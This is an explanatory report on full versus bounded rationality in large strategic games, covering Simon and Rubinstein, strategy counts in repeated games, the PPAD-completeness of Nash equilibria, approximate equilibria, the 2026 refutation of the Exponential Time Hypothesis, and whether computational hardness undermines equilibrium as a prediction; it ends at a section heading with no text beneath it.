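# Full or bounded rationality as the model for large strategic games with hard-to-compute equilibria

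## What do full and bounded rationality mean, and when is a game large?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what other people choose. Examples include chess, poker, auctions, wage bargaining and arms races. Most of the theory rests on the idea of an equilibrium, a state of play in which every participant is doing as well as possible given what the others are doing. Most applications assume that the participants will find an equilibrium, however complicated the situation is. Some economists have doubted this since the 1950s. Computer scientists later gave the doubt a mathematical form by proving that, for many classes of games, finding an equilibrium is as hard as other problems for which nobody has a fast method.

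### A small game

In matching pennies two players, Row and Column, each lay down a coin with heads or tails showing. If the coins match, Row wins a dollar from Column. If they differ, Column wins a dollar from Row. The numbers that measure how good an outcome is for a player are payoffs, and a payoff table lists them for every combination of strategies, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
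|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

One player's gain is always the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. A pure strategy is a complete plan of play, and here the only two are "heads" and "tails". No pair of pure strategies is stable, because in every cell the loser would have won by switching. A player can also use a mixed strategy, a random choice among pure strategies with fixed probabilities. If Row shows heads 60 percent of the time, Column can play tails every time, and Row loses 20 cents a round on average. If Row plays each strategy half the time, Row breaks even on average whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column.

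The pair of fifty-fifty strategies is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one such equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. His theorem does not provide a quick way to find one.

A game tree describes the same game move by move. If Row goes first and Column sees Row's coin, a complete plan for Column must cover both cases, so Column has four pure strategies instead of two: always heads, always tails, copy Row, or do the opposite of Row. If Row covers the coin, Column cannot tell which of two points in the tree play has reached, so Column must make the same choice at both and the game is matching pennies again. Listing every complete plan turns any tree into a payoff table. Theorists usually assume perfect recall,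 meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes, this assumption makes randomising separately at each move equivalent to drawing one complete plan at the start.

### Full rationality

Ariel Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) lists what economists assume about a rational decision maker. This person knows every available alternative, can rank them all, and makes the same choice however the options are described. The person also has the calculating skill needed to find the best choice, and makes no mistakes. This last assumption is the one in dispute here. Rubinstein warned that "choose the alternative with the highest utility" may be harder to carry out than it looks.

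In a full-rationality model of a game, every player chooses a best strategy from the complete strategy set, with no limit on calculation. How much the players must calculate depends on how one interprets the equilibrium. In one interpretation, each player already knows how the others behave, perhaps from long experience, and needs only to find a best reply. In the other, which Rubinstein treats separately, players know only the rules and the payoffs and must work out how the others will behave, while the others do the same.

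The calculation can be infeasible even when no information is hidden. Early in the twentieth century, Ernst Zermelo gave an argument that in principle solves chess. It starts from the final positions, each a win, a loss or a draw, and works backward, giving each earlier position the result of the best continuation for the player whose turn it is. Chess is finite, so the procedure eventually reaches the opening position, which proves that White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. But as Rubinstein pointed out, nobody can calculate which of these is true this way, because the number of steps is far beyond any human being. A full-rationality model of chess still assumes that both players follow the optimal strategies.

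### Bounded rationality from Simon to Rubinstein

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing this "global rationality" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity people actually have. He gave game-theoretical models as an example of the ideal that human reasoning only crudely approximates. The term "bounded rationality" came two years later. In his entry for The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), Simon defined it as rational choice that takes account of the decision maker's limits of knowledge and computation.

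Simon's paper describes two simplifications that recur throughout the later literature. A chooser may look only at a "considered" subset of the alternatives, and may sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of ranking them finely. For example, a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon tried a similar approach on two middle-game chess positions, where eight moves by each side allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations. He looked for a clearly won position and then checked the opponent's replies, which reduced the number of lines to examine to fewer than 100. Such a search is not guaranteed to find the best move.

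Rubinstein uses the term more narrowly, requiring a model of bounded rationality to include the procedure by which people reach their decisions. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, Rubinstein (2021) writes that if the agents in a model violate a requirement of rationality and the modeller specifies no reasoning that accounts for it, the model is a bad model and not a model of bounded rationality.

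His 1998 book gives an example of what he wants. Two traders each hold two units of a good, and each unit is worth 1 to its holder and 3 to the other trader. Each decides how many units to hand over. Keeping both units is best whatever the other trader does, so in the only Nash equilibrium nobody trades. Suppose instead that the payoffs stay the same but each trader tries every option once, against a randomly drawn opponent, and sticks with whichever did best. No trade is still a stable outcome, but so is a second one in which about 52 percent of traders keep everything, 28 percent hand over one unit and 20 percent hand over both. This happens because some traders meet a generous opponent when they try handing over units, and wrongly conclude that handing them over is the best option.

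In the broader usage, a boundedly rational model is any model that limits players' calculation, memory or foresight. A model that only deletes the complicated strategies from a game qualifies. Rubinstein would accept it only if the deletion represented some recognisable way of thinking.

### What a model is for

Simon read a draft of Rubinstein's book and disliked much of it. He wrote that its models came from armchair reasoning, and that economics needed evidence about how people decide more than it needed further models. Rubinstein replied that the two of them wanted different things from a theory. For this report, his list of possible aims reduces to three: predicting behaviour, giving advice, and clarifying the concepts people use when they think about strategic situations. (He separates sharpening economists' intuitions from linking concepts, but both are forms of clarification.) Whether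 something counts as an objection to full rationality depends on the aim.

A predictive model is tested against what players do. Economists have long defended the rational-man assumption by saying that people may behave *as if* they maximised. For example, a consumer who follows the rule of thumb of spending a fixed share α of income on one good and the rest on another buys exactly what a person maximising the utility function x₁^α x₂^(1−α) would buy. The defence works there because the rule is so easy to follow. In a large game, it requires a comparably easy process that brings players to an equilibrium, and the hardness results are directly relevant to whether one exists.

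An adviser can ignore much of this, because the fifty-fifty strategy in matching pennies protects Row whether or not Column can calculate anything. The adviser does need to know whether somebody can compute the strategy and whether a different one would do better. Rubinstein noted that if perfect play in chess leads to a draw, a player facing a weak opponent may do better with a riskier strategy that wins. A standard for judging play is also different from advice about how to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the distinction with arithmetic, where Peano's axioms determine what counts as correct but are no way to teach a child to add. Similarly, an equilibrium that nobody can compute could still serve as a standard for judging play.

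A model meant to clarify concepts does not have to predict accurately or give usable advice, and in his 2021 paper Rubinstein compares models to stories. But he does not think this excuses the assumption of full rationality. Strange assumptions could be acceptable in a theory that produced reliable forecasts, but a theory meant to show how ideas are related needs assumptions that are plausible in themselves.

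### Counting strategies

Games become large much faster than you would expect from their rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs in Rubinstein's 2021 paper, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. When the game is played once, each player has two pure strategies.

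If the same two people play twice, and each sees the result of the first round before the second, a strategy must specify what to do after every history, meaning every possible record of play so far. The five histories are the blank record at the start and the four possible results of round one. With two options at each, a player has 2⁵ = 32 pure strategies. A third round adds 16 histories, for a total of 21, which gives each player 2²¹ pure strategies, or more than two million.

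| Rounds | Histories | Pure strategies per player | Cells in the payoff table | Endings in the game tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 3 | 21 | 2,097,152 | about 4.4 trillion | 64 |
| 4 | 85 | about 3.9 × 10²⁵ | about 1.5 × 10⁵¹ | 256 |

In general, T rounds give (4^T − 1)/3 histories, and the number of strategies is 2 raised to that power, so it grows doubly exponentially. For one hundred rounds, the formula gives a number with about 1.6 × 10⁵⁹ digits. Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that writing it down would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Some of these strategies differ only in what they prescribe after moves that the player's own strategy rules out. Merging such duplicates cuts the 32 strategies to 8 and the two million to 128, but for a hundred rounds it still leaves a number with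 some 10²⁹ digits. Neyman responds by admitting only strategies that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can carry out.

The last two columns of the table describe the same games. A three-round game fits on a sheet of paper as a tree but needs trillions of cells as a payoff table. Whether a game is "large" therefore depends on how it is described. The most compact description, "play this game a hundred times", takes one line.

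### From large to hard

A large game can be easy to solve. In the hundred-round Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoning backward from the last round shows that defecting every time is an equilibrium. Both players defect in round 100 because no round follows it. Play in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Hardness is a property of a whole class of games and of the methods for solving them.

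Computer scientists measure a method's speed by how its number of steps grows with n, the length of the input. In polynomial time, the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. In exponential time, it is multiplied by a constant factor each time n increases by one, as 2ⁿ is. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that performs a billion steps a second takes a thousandth of a second for n³ steps and around 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ. For games, it matters what n measures, because a method that is fast relative to the size of the payoff table is useless when the table is too large to write down.

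The class P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP contains those for which some method can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. For example, it is easy to check a school timetable for clashes, but finding a timetable without clashes may be very hard. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but the question was still open in November 2026, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). Finding a Nash equilibrium, which always exists, belongs to a related class called PPAD.

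NP-hardness does not mean that a problem is known to take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem about meeting a list of logical conditions at once, takes fully exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had generated a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Moon reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026). *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that the company checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the refutation does not make P equal to NP and gives no practical shortcut for every hard problem. Hardness results also usually concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on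 every input, but not one that is fast on most of the games people play.

### The dispute

Critics of full rationality argue from these results that players in large games cannot in general be finding equilibria, so a model should include the limits under which they choose. Defenders reply that strategies computed from a full-rationality model may be worth playing even if nobody would find them unaided. They add that in many of the most important games the players are governments, banks and large firms, which have staff, money and computers. Rubinstein, who does not himself defend full rationality, gives another reason to be cautious about the alternatives. There are infinitely many ways to fall short of perfect rationality, and a modeller who may pick any of them can explain almost anything, so the assumption of full rationality may serve more to constrain the modeller than to describe people.

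## How hard is it to compute an equilibrium?

Equilibria are easy to compute in two-player zero-sum games. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, finds one in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, and a related method does the same for game trees. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for games in which the players' interests are only partly opposed, even when there are only two players.

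### Why NP-completeness does not fit

The usual way to show that a problem is hard is to prove it NP-hard. *Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) gives the example of a company with 150 employees, many of whom do not get along. The task is to pick a committee of fifteen with no incompatible pair, or to report correctly that none exists. Anyone can check a proposed committee in minutes, but there are more than 10¹⁵ to try. Part of the difficulty is not knowing in advance whether a suitable committee exists, whereas Nash's theorem guarantees that a Nash equilibrium does.

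Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou showed that this difference matters. If finding an equilibrium were NP-hard in the usual sense, there would be a quick translation, called a reduction, that turns any committee problem into a game and any equilibrium of that game into either a valid committee or a correct report that none exists. When no valid committee exists, the game still has an equilibrium, which would be a short proof of impossibility because anyone could check it and run the translation. Every problem in NP that has no solution would then have such a proof. Most computer scientists think this is false, so they do not expect anyone to prove Nash's problem NP-hard.

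It could still be too hard for any polynomial-time method. In 1994 Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class for problems of this kind.

### The line-following problem

The central problem in PPAD is called End-of-Line. It concerns a graph whose points are all the strings of r zeros and ones. Two short programs describe the graph. S gives a point's successor, and P gives its predecessor. An arrow runs from v to w if S(v) = w and P(w) = v. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph can contain only paths, loops and isolated points. The all-zeros point has an arrow out and none in, so it is one end of a path. The task is to find another end. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) states this formally as finding a point v where P(S(v)) ≠ v, or a nonzero v where S(P(v)) ≠ v.

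With r = 3 there are eight points. The arrows might run 000 → 110 → 011 → 101, with 001, 010 and 111 forming a loop and 100 on its own. Following the arrows from 000 leads to the answer, 101, in three steps. With r = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ points, and the path may pass through most of them. Another end must exist, because a path has two, but walking there could take longer than the age of the universe. A solver might find a shortcut by studying the programs themselves, but nobody knows one that always works.

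PPAD consists of the search problems that reduce to End-of-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other problem in PPAD reduces to it, so a fast method for one PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD.

PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. Every problem in PPAD would be easy if P equalled NP, and could be easy even if P and NP differ. Cryptography provides some independent evidence that PPAD is hard. In *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring*, Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues show that PPAD is hard if two problems that cryptographers already rely on are hard.

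### From games to lines and back

Nash's proof suggests a way to turn a game into a line. It uses a rule that takes any combination of mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities slightly towards the actions that would do better. The equilibria are exactly the rule's fixed points, the combinations it leaves unchanged.

Suppose for simplicity that the combinations form a triangle. To search for a fixed point, we cut it into tiny triangles and give every corner one of three colours, according to the direction in which the rule moves it. If a tiny triangle has all three colours, the rule moves its corners in conflicting directions even though they are very close together. The rule therefore hardly moves anything there, and the triangle contains an approximate fixed point. To find such a triangle, we treat every edge with one red end and one yellow end as a door. A tiny triangle with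 a door has only that one if its third corner is blue, and two if its third corner is red or yellow. All other triangles have none. Someone who walks through the doors therefore never has to choose between ways forward, and can get stuck only in a three-coloured triangle. An extra layer of triangles around the outside ensures that there is a single way in. The tiny triangles are the points of an End-of-Line graph, and the entrance is its known end.

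The opposite reduction, from End-of-Line to games, proves that finding an equilibrium is at least as hard as End-of-Line. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou found it in 2005. They embedded the path in a cube and defined a continuous function with fixed points only near the path's unknown ends. Then they built a game whose players carry out the arithmetic of that function.

Their adding device shows how players can do arithmetic. Each player has two actions, 0 and 1, and the probability of playing 1 represents a number. Players X and Y represent x and y, and player Z's number, z, should be their sum. A helper, W, gets x + y on average from playing 0 and z from playing 1. Z gets a payoff of 1 for choosing a different action from W. If z were less than x + y, W would play 0 and Z would play 1 for certain, which pushes z up to 1. If z were greater than x + y, W would play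 1 and Z would play 0, which pushes z down to 0. So in any equilibrium z equals x + y, or 1 if the sum is larger than 1. Other small groups of players multiply and compare numbers. Feeding the final outputs back in as inputs forces every equilibrium to represent a fixed point of the function, from which one can read off an end of a path.

This game has a huge number of players, each affected by only a few others. The last step replaces them with a handful of new players. Each new player chooses which original player to act for and what action to take for that player. A side game makes the new players spread their choices evenly among the original players.

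Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete with four or more players. Within months, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, and independently Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, extended the result to three players. In 2006 Chen and Deng proved it for two players. A fast general method for finding equilibria, even in two-player games, therefore exists only if every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly.

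Equilibria can be hard to compute even when payoffs are simple. Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games*, study two-player games in which every payoff is 0 or 1. An equilibrium can be found in polynomial time if each strategy has at most two wins, but the problem is PPAD-hard if the limit is three. Zero-sum games can also be hard. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in zero-sum games between two teams whose members share a goal but cannot coordinate perfectly.

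With three or more players, the probabilities in an equilibrium can be irrational numbers. Nash described a simplified three-player poker game whose only equilibrium involves the square root of 321. PPAD-completeness for three or more players therefore refers to equilibria with a very small error. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) explains that computing an exact equilibrium is complete for a different class, FIXP, which covers exact fixed points. The same paper lists PPAD-completeness results for competitive markets, cake cutting, and first- and second-price auctions.

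### Asking for a particular equilibrium

A game can have many equilibria, and players or their advisers may care which one they get. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a stated payoff. This problem can be NP-hard because such an equilibrium may not exist.

A small game shows the link with the committee problem. Row and Column each name one person from a network of friends. If they name two people who are not friends, both get 0. If they name two friends, both get 1. If they name the same person, Row gets 1.5 and Column gets 0.5. Row wants to match and Column wants to avoid it, as in matching pennies, but both want to stay among friends. The question is whether some equilibrium gives Row at least 1 + 1/(2k) and Column at least 1 − 1/(2k). These amounts add up to 2, the highest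 possible total, so the players must never name a pair of strangers. Working through the best replies shows that both must choose with equal probability from the same k people, all of them friends with one another, and that no outsider can be a friend of all k. Answering the question for every k therefore gives the size of the largest group of mutual friends. Nobody knows a method for finding that size that is much faster than trying all the groups, as Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), using a group of 300 on Facebook as his example.

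Another option is to ask for less than an equilibrium and require only that no player choose the worst possible response to the others. In *The computational intractability of not worst-responding*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) found that any solution concept with this guarantee is as intractable as a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

Correlated equilibrium is a more promising alternative. A mediator draws a combination of strategies at random and privately tells each player their part, and nobody can gain by disobeying. Linear programming finds such an equilibrium quickly from a payoff table. In a game tree, the mediator would have to recommend complete plans, and there are far too many to list. For years nobody knew how hard this version of the problem was. In *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026)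 proved that it is in PPAD for any number of players with perfect recall. So finding a correlated equilibrium in a tree is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium from a payoff table, and it could be easier. They proved PPAD-hardness only for a version that limits how many combinations the mediator may draw from. They derived these results with the AI model GPT Astra 6.2.

### Games described by their rules

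All these results measure difficulty against the length of a payoff table or a game tree. Nobody could write down either one for chess. People describe it instead by its rules, which fit on a page or two.

To study chess as a class of games, theorists generalise it to an n × n board with more pieces. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no method can decide who wins from any given position in generalised chess in less than exponential time. Zermelo's backward reasoning still works, but the number of steps is roughly proportional to the number of positions, which grows exponentially with the size of the board.

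Unlike the results on PPAD and NP, the hardness result for generalised chess requires no unproved assumption, because mathematicians have known since the 1960s that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time. Generalised chess is zero-sum and hides no information, so the difficulty comes entirely from the game's compact description. The theorem concerns how the difficulty grows with the size of the board, so it does not settle how much work it would take to solve ordinary chess, which is a single finite game.

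### Approximate equilibria

A player who could gain only a fraction of a cent by switching has little reason to look for a better strategy, so an approximate equilibrium may be good enough. By convention, all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that the two-player problem remains PPAD-complete if ε has to shrink in proportion to some power of 1/n, where n is the number of strategies. Researchers have therefore concentrated on values of ε that stay fixed as the game grows.

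In a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, an approximate equilibrium with an error of 0.5 is easy to find. Let i be any strategy for Row, let j be Column's best reply to i, and let k be Row's best reply to j. Column plays j, and Row plays i and k with equal probability. Row plays a best reply half the time, and j is a best reply to i, which Row also plays half the time, so neither player can gain more than 0.5 by switching strategies.

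The best polynomial-time guarantee then improved slowly, from 0.5 in 2006 to about 0.339 in 2008 and one third in 2023 (Li and Li, 2026). In October 2026, Li and Li lowered it to about 0.3095 in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, proposed and refined candidate algorithms and developed the proof of the guarantee. In the same month, Jaillet and Farina (2026) reached about 0.293 for games in which both players face the same choices and payoffs, in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*. Their method solves a series of zero-sum games, which are easy to solve, and uses the solutions to repair a starting strategy. For three players, the best guarantee is 0.5.

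These errors are still much larger than an adviser would want. In matching pennies, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, suppose Row plays heads 80 percent of the time and Column plays heads and tails equally often. Column could raise its expected payoff by 0.3 by always playing tails, yet this pair of strategies meets the new two-player guarantee.

Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a slower method that works for any fixed ε. It relies on the existence of approximate equilibria that mix only a few strategies, and takes about n^(log n/ε²) steps, a running time called quasi-polynomial. For n = 1,000, and ignoring ε, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while n³ is 10⁹ and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

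Aviad Rubinstein, a computer scientist (the economist quoted earlier is Ariel Rubinstein), proved that this method is close to the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD is true. Under this hypothesis, End-of-Line takes roughly exponential time in the length of the two programs. In *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2015), he first studied games with many players who each have two actions and interact with at most three others. He proved that, for some fixed ε, finding an approximate equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete. In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016), he showed that if the hypothesis is true, the two-player problem takes quasi-polynomial time for some fixed ε.

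Proving hardness for some fixed ε leaves a wide range of larger errors unresolved. *Pure-Circuit*, a 2022 paper by Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley and colleagues, notes that the constant from Rubinstein's 2015 proof would be very small even if every step were optimised. For two-player games, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method could reach an error of 0.1, or even 0.01.

More is known when there are many players. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed error below 1, there is some number of players for which finding an approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time, again assuming the hypothesis about PPAD. This holds even for an error of 0.99, which allows a player to forgo almost the whole range of payoffs. The exact threshold is known for games with many players who each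 have two actions and a few neighbours. If everyone plays fifty-fifty, the error is at most 0.5, and Deligkas and colleagues proved that doing better by any fixed amount is PPAD-hard.

Many of these proofs use networks of arithmetic gates, for which the threshold of hardness is also known. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) shows that finding consistent values is PPAD-complete if each gate may be off by any fixed amount below 1/6, and takes polynomial time from 1/6 upward. A related conjecture, PCP for PPAD, is that the problem stays hard even if a small fraction of the gates may fail completely. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof. This means that some of the hardness remains even when a few players play nowhere near a best reply.

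### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Under the original Exponential Time Hypothesis, solving it takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's models refuted this hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports an independent refutation from the same month, with a core algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input.

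Only some of the results about equilibria depend on the hypothesis:

| Result | What must be true for it to rule out a fast method |
|---|---|
| Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete | Some problems in PPAD are outside P |
| Finding an equilibrium with a guaranteed payoff is NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Generalised chess takes exponential time | Nothing further |
| Approximating the best equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time | The Exponential Time Hypothesis, now refuted |
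| Approximating any equilibrium of a two-player game takes quasi-polynomial time | The Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, still open |

Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein proved the bound for the best equilibrium, meaning an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the highest available. The premise of their published proof no longer holds, but most of its content can probably be saved. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out that the new algorithms take 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, where the exponent is only slightly smaller than n. They propose relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. Many older lower bounds follow from it with a small loss. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein showed that a polynomial-time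 method for their problem would solve satisfiability in roughly 2^√n steps. The Satisfiability Hypothesis implies that no algorithm is that fast, so it still rules out a polynomial-time method.

Aviad Rubinstein's 2016 bound depends on the separate hypothesis about End-of-Line. Deng and colleagues write that the refutations do not directly contradict this hypothesis, because its original formulation already allows for savings of the size the new algorithms achieve. The bound therefore has not been refuted, but the hypothesis deserves somewhat less confidence than before because it was modelled on one that turned out to be false.

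The new algorithms don't help anyone solve an actual game. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. The version in the main text needs at least 2^(10¹⁰) variables, and a version in an appendix needs 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, both versions are exhaustive search.

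Whether P equals NP remains open. In December 2026 Fortnow wrote that he still believes the two differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. If they were equal, polynomial-time methods would exist for finding an equilibrium of a two-player game from its payoff table, even one with a guaranteed payoff, but generalised chess would still take exponential time.

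## Does computational hardness show that real players do not play equilibria?

The hardness results are about algorithms, and applying them to people takes a further argument. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) wrote that nobody should take an equilibrium concept seriously as a prediction unless it is efficiently computable. They thought it "ludicrous" to expect people to arrive at an equilibrium that the world's fastest computers would need lifetimes of the universe to find. In *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain making the same point: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market."

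Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the players of a game are at an equilibrium, some process brought them there.
2. That process is a feasible computation, meaning that a computer could reproduce it in polynomial time.
3. No feasible computation finds an equilibrium in every game of the class.
4. So in some games of the class the players do not reach an equilibrium, and equilibrium cannot be the general prediction.

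Papadimitriou told Communications of the ACM in 2018 that computational hardness gives Nash equilibrium "very serious credibility problems" as the central concept of game theory. Daskalakis was more cautious in a 2009 interview with MIT News, saying that where computers cannot find an equilibrium, people probably haven't either, but that most games might still turn out to be easy to solve.

### Does anyone have to calculate?

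This argument holds against the defence that people only need to behave *as if* they had calculated, because none of its premises requires a person to calculate anything. Papadimitriou says in The Week's *Could economics benefit from computer science thinking?* that nature and people "are doing some kind of computation" whether they know it or not. Roughgarden argues first that a person chooses a strategy through some process in their head, and that there is no reason to think a computer could not simulate this process, at least approximately. He then argues that a group's behaviour is a series of such choices and of interactions between the people making them. If each choice takes polynomial time to simulate, and there are polynomially many people and interactions, a computer can simulate the whole group in polynomial time. Simulating a market that reliably found equilibria would therefore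 be a fast algorithm for finding them.

Treating society as a very large computer that has been running for a long time does little to overcome the hardness results, because the longest possible path in the line-following problem of the previous section grows exponentially. If ten billion people each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second for a century, they would perform about 3 × 10³⁴ operations, enough to walk a path of 2¹¹⁴ points. Lengthening the name of each point by ten binary digits makes the longest possible path about a thousand times longer. The game theorist Ehud Kalai, in his *Technical Perspective* (2009) on the work of Daskalakis and his colleagues, adds that real players are worse placed than the algorithms in the theorems, because an algorithm can coordinate all the players centrally, while people in a market are dispersed and uncoordinated.

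The argument here has a gap, though I don't think it is a large one. Checking an equilibrium is much easier than finding one, since each player only has to confirm that no other strategy would do better. Someone could therefore choose an equilibrium first and design a game around it so that nobody else could find it, much as a code-maker multiplies two primes that nobody else can recover from the product. If the designer then announced the equilibrium, the players would have no reason to depart from it. Equilibrium would predict play well in such a game, but because of the announcement, not because players generally tend to find equilibria.

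### Hard games and ordinary games

The claim that no efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium in every game depends on the unproved assumption that some problems in PPAD lie outside P, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that computer scientists can be wrong about such assumptions. But a proof that PPAD is easy would have to provide a shortcut through every line-following problem, and a partial result counts against that. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved that any method for finding approximate fixed points needs exponential time in the worst case if it can only evaluate the function at chosen points and cannot use information about how the function is built.

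Most of the resistance from economists is to the requirement that an algorithm work on every game. Kalai writes that a game designed to defeat an algorithm is unlikely to be natural in applications. He compares this to the simplex method for linear programming, which takes exponential time on specially built problems but works well on the problems people have. Roughgarden, who finds economists reluctant to accept critiques of this kind, agrees with them on this point. He thinks the elaborate structure of the games in the hardness proofs is unlikely to occur in practice. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, observes more broadly of hard problems that, apart from breaking codes, few real-world tasks still require P to equal NP.

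Roughgarden's answer is that anyone who thinks real games are easy should say what makes them easy and prove it. Congestion games, which economists use to model traffic and competition for resources, are a good test. Suppose that two drivers, Ann and Bob, travel from Home to Work on these roads:

| Road | Cost to each driver on it |
|---|---|
| Home to North | 2 × number of drivers |
| Home to South | 5 |
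| North to Work | 7 |
| South to Work | 3 × number of drivers |
| North to South | 0 |

Ann starts by going through South, at a cost of 5 + 3 = 8, and Bob through North, at a cost of 2 + 7 = 9. Ann can lower her cost to 4 + 0 + 3 = 7 by driving to North, taking the free link to South and going on to Work. Her switch raises Bob's cost to 11. Bob then copies her route, which leaves each of them with a cost of 10. Neither can now gain by changing routes, so they have reached a pure equilibrium, although both have higher costs than at the start.

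Robert Rosenthal proved that this kind of adjustment always ends in an equilibrium. Suppose that for each road we add the cost with one driver on it, the cost with two, and so on up to the number actually using it, and then sum over all roads. Each switch lowers this total by exactly what the driver saves. In the example, the total starts at 17, then falls to 16 when Ann switches and to 15 when Bob does. Because there are finitely many combinations of routes, the total cannot keep falling, so the drivers must eventually stop switching.

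Even in congestion games, which economists chose for their good behaviour, players may keep switching strategies for a long time. In some congestion games with n players and two strategies each, the number of switches grows exponentially with n, whichever player moves next, and this result needs no unproved assumption. Whether an approximate equilibrium is easier to reach depends on the details of the game. Chien and Sinclair showed that players who switch only for a worthwhile saving reach one in polynomial time if they all choose from the same routes and costs do not jump too sharply. Skopalik and Vöcking showed that if different players have different routes, reaching even an approximate equilibrium this way can take exponentially many steps.

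### Near enough to equilibrium

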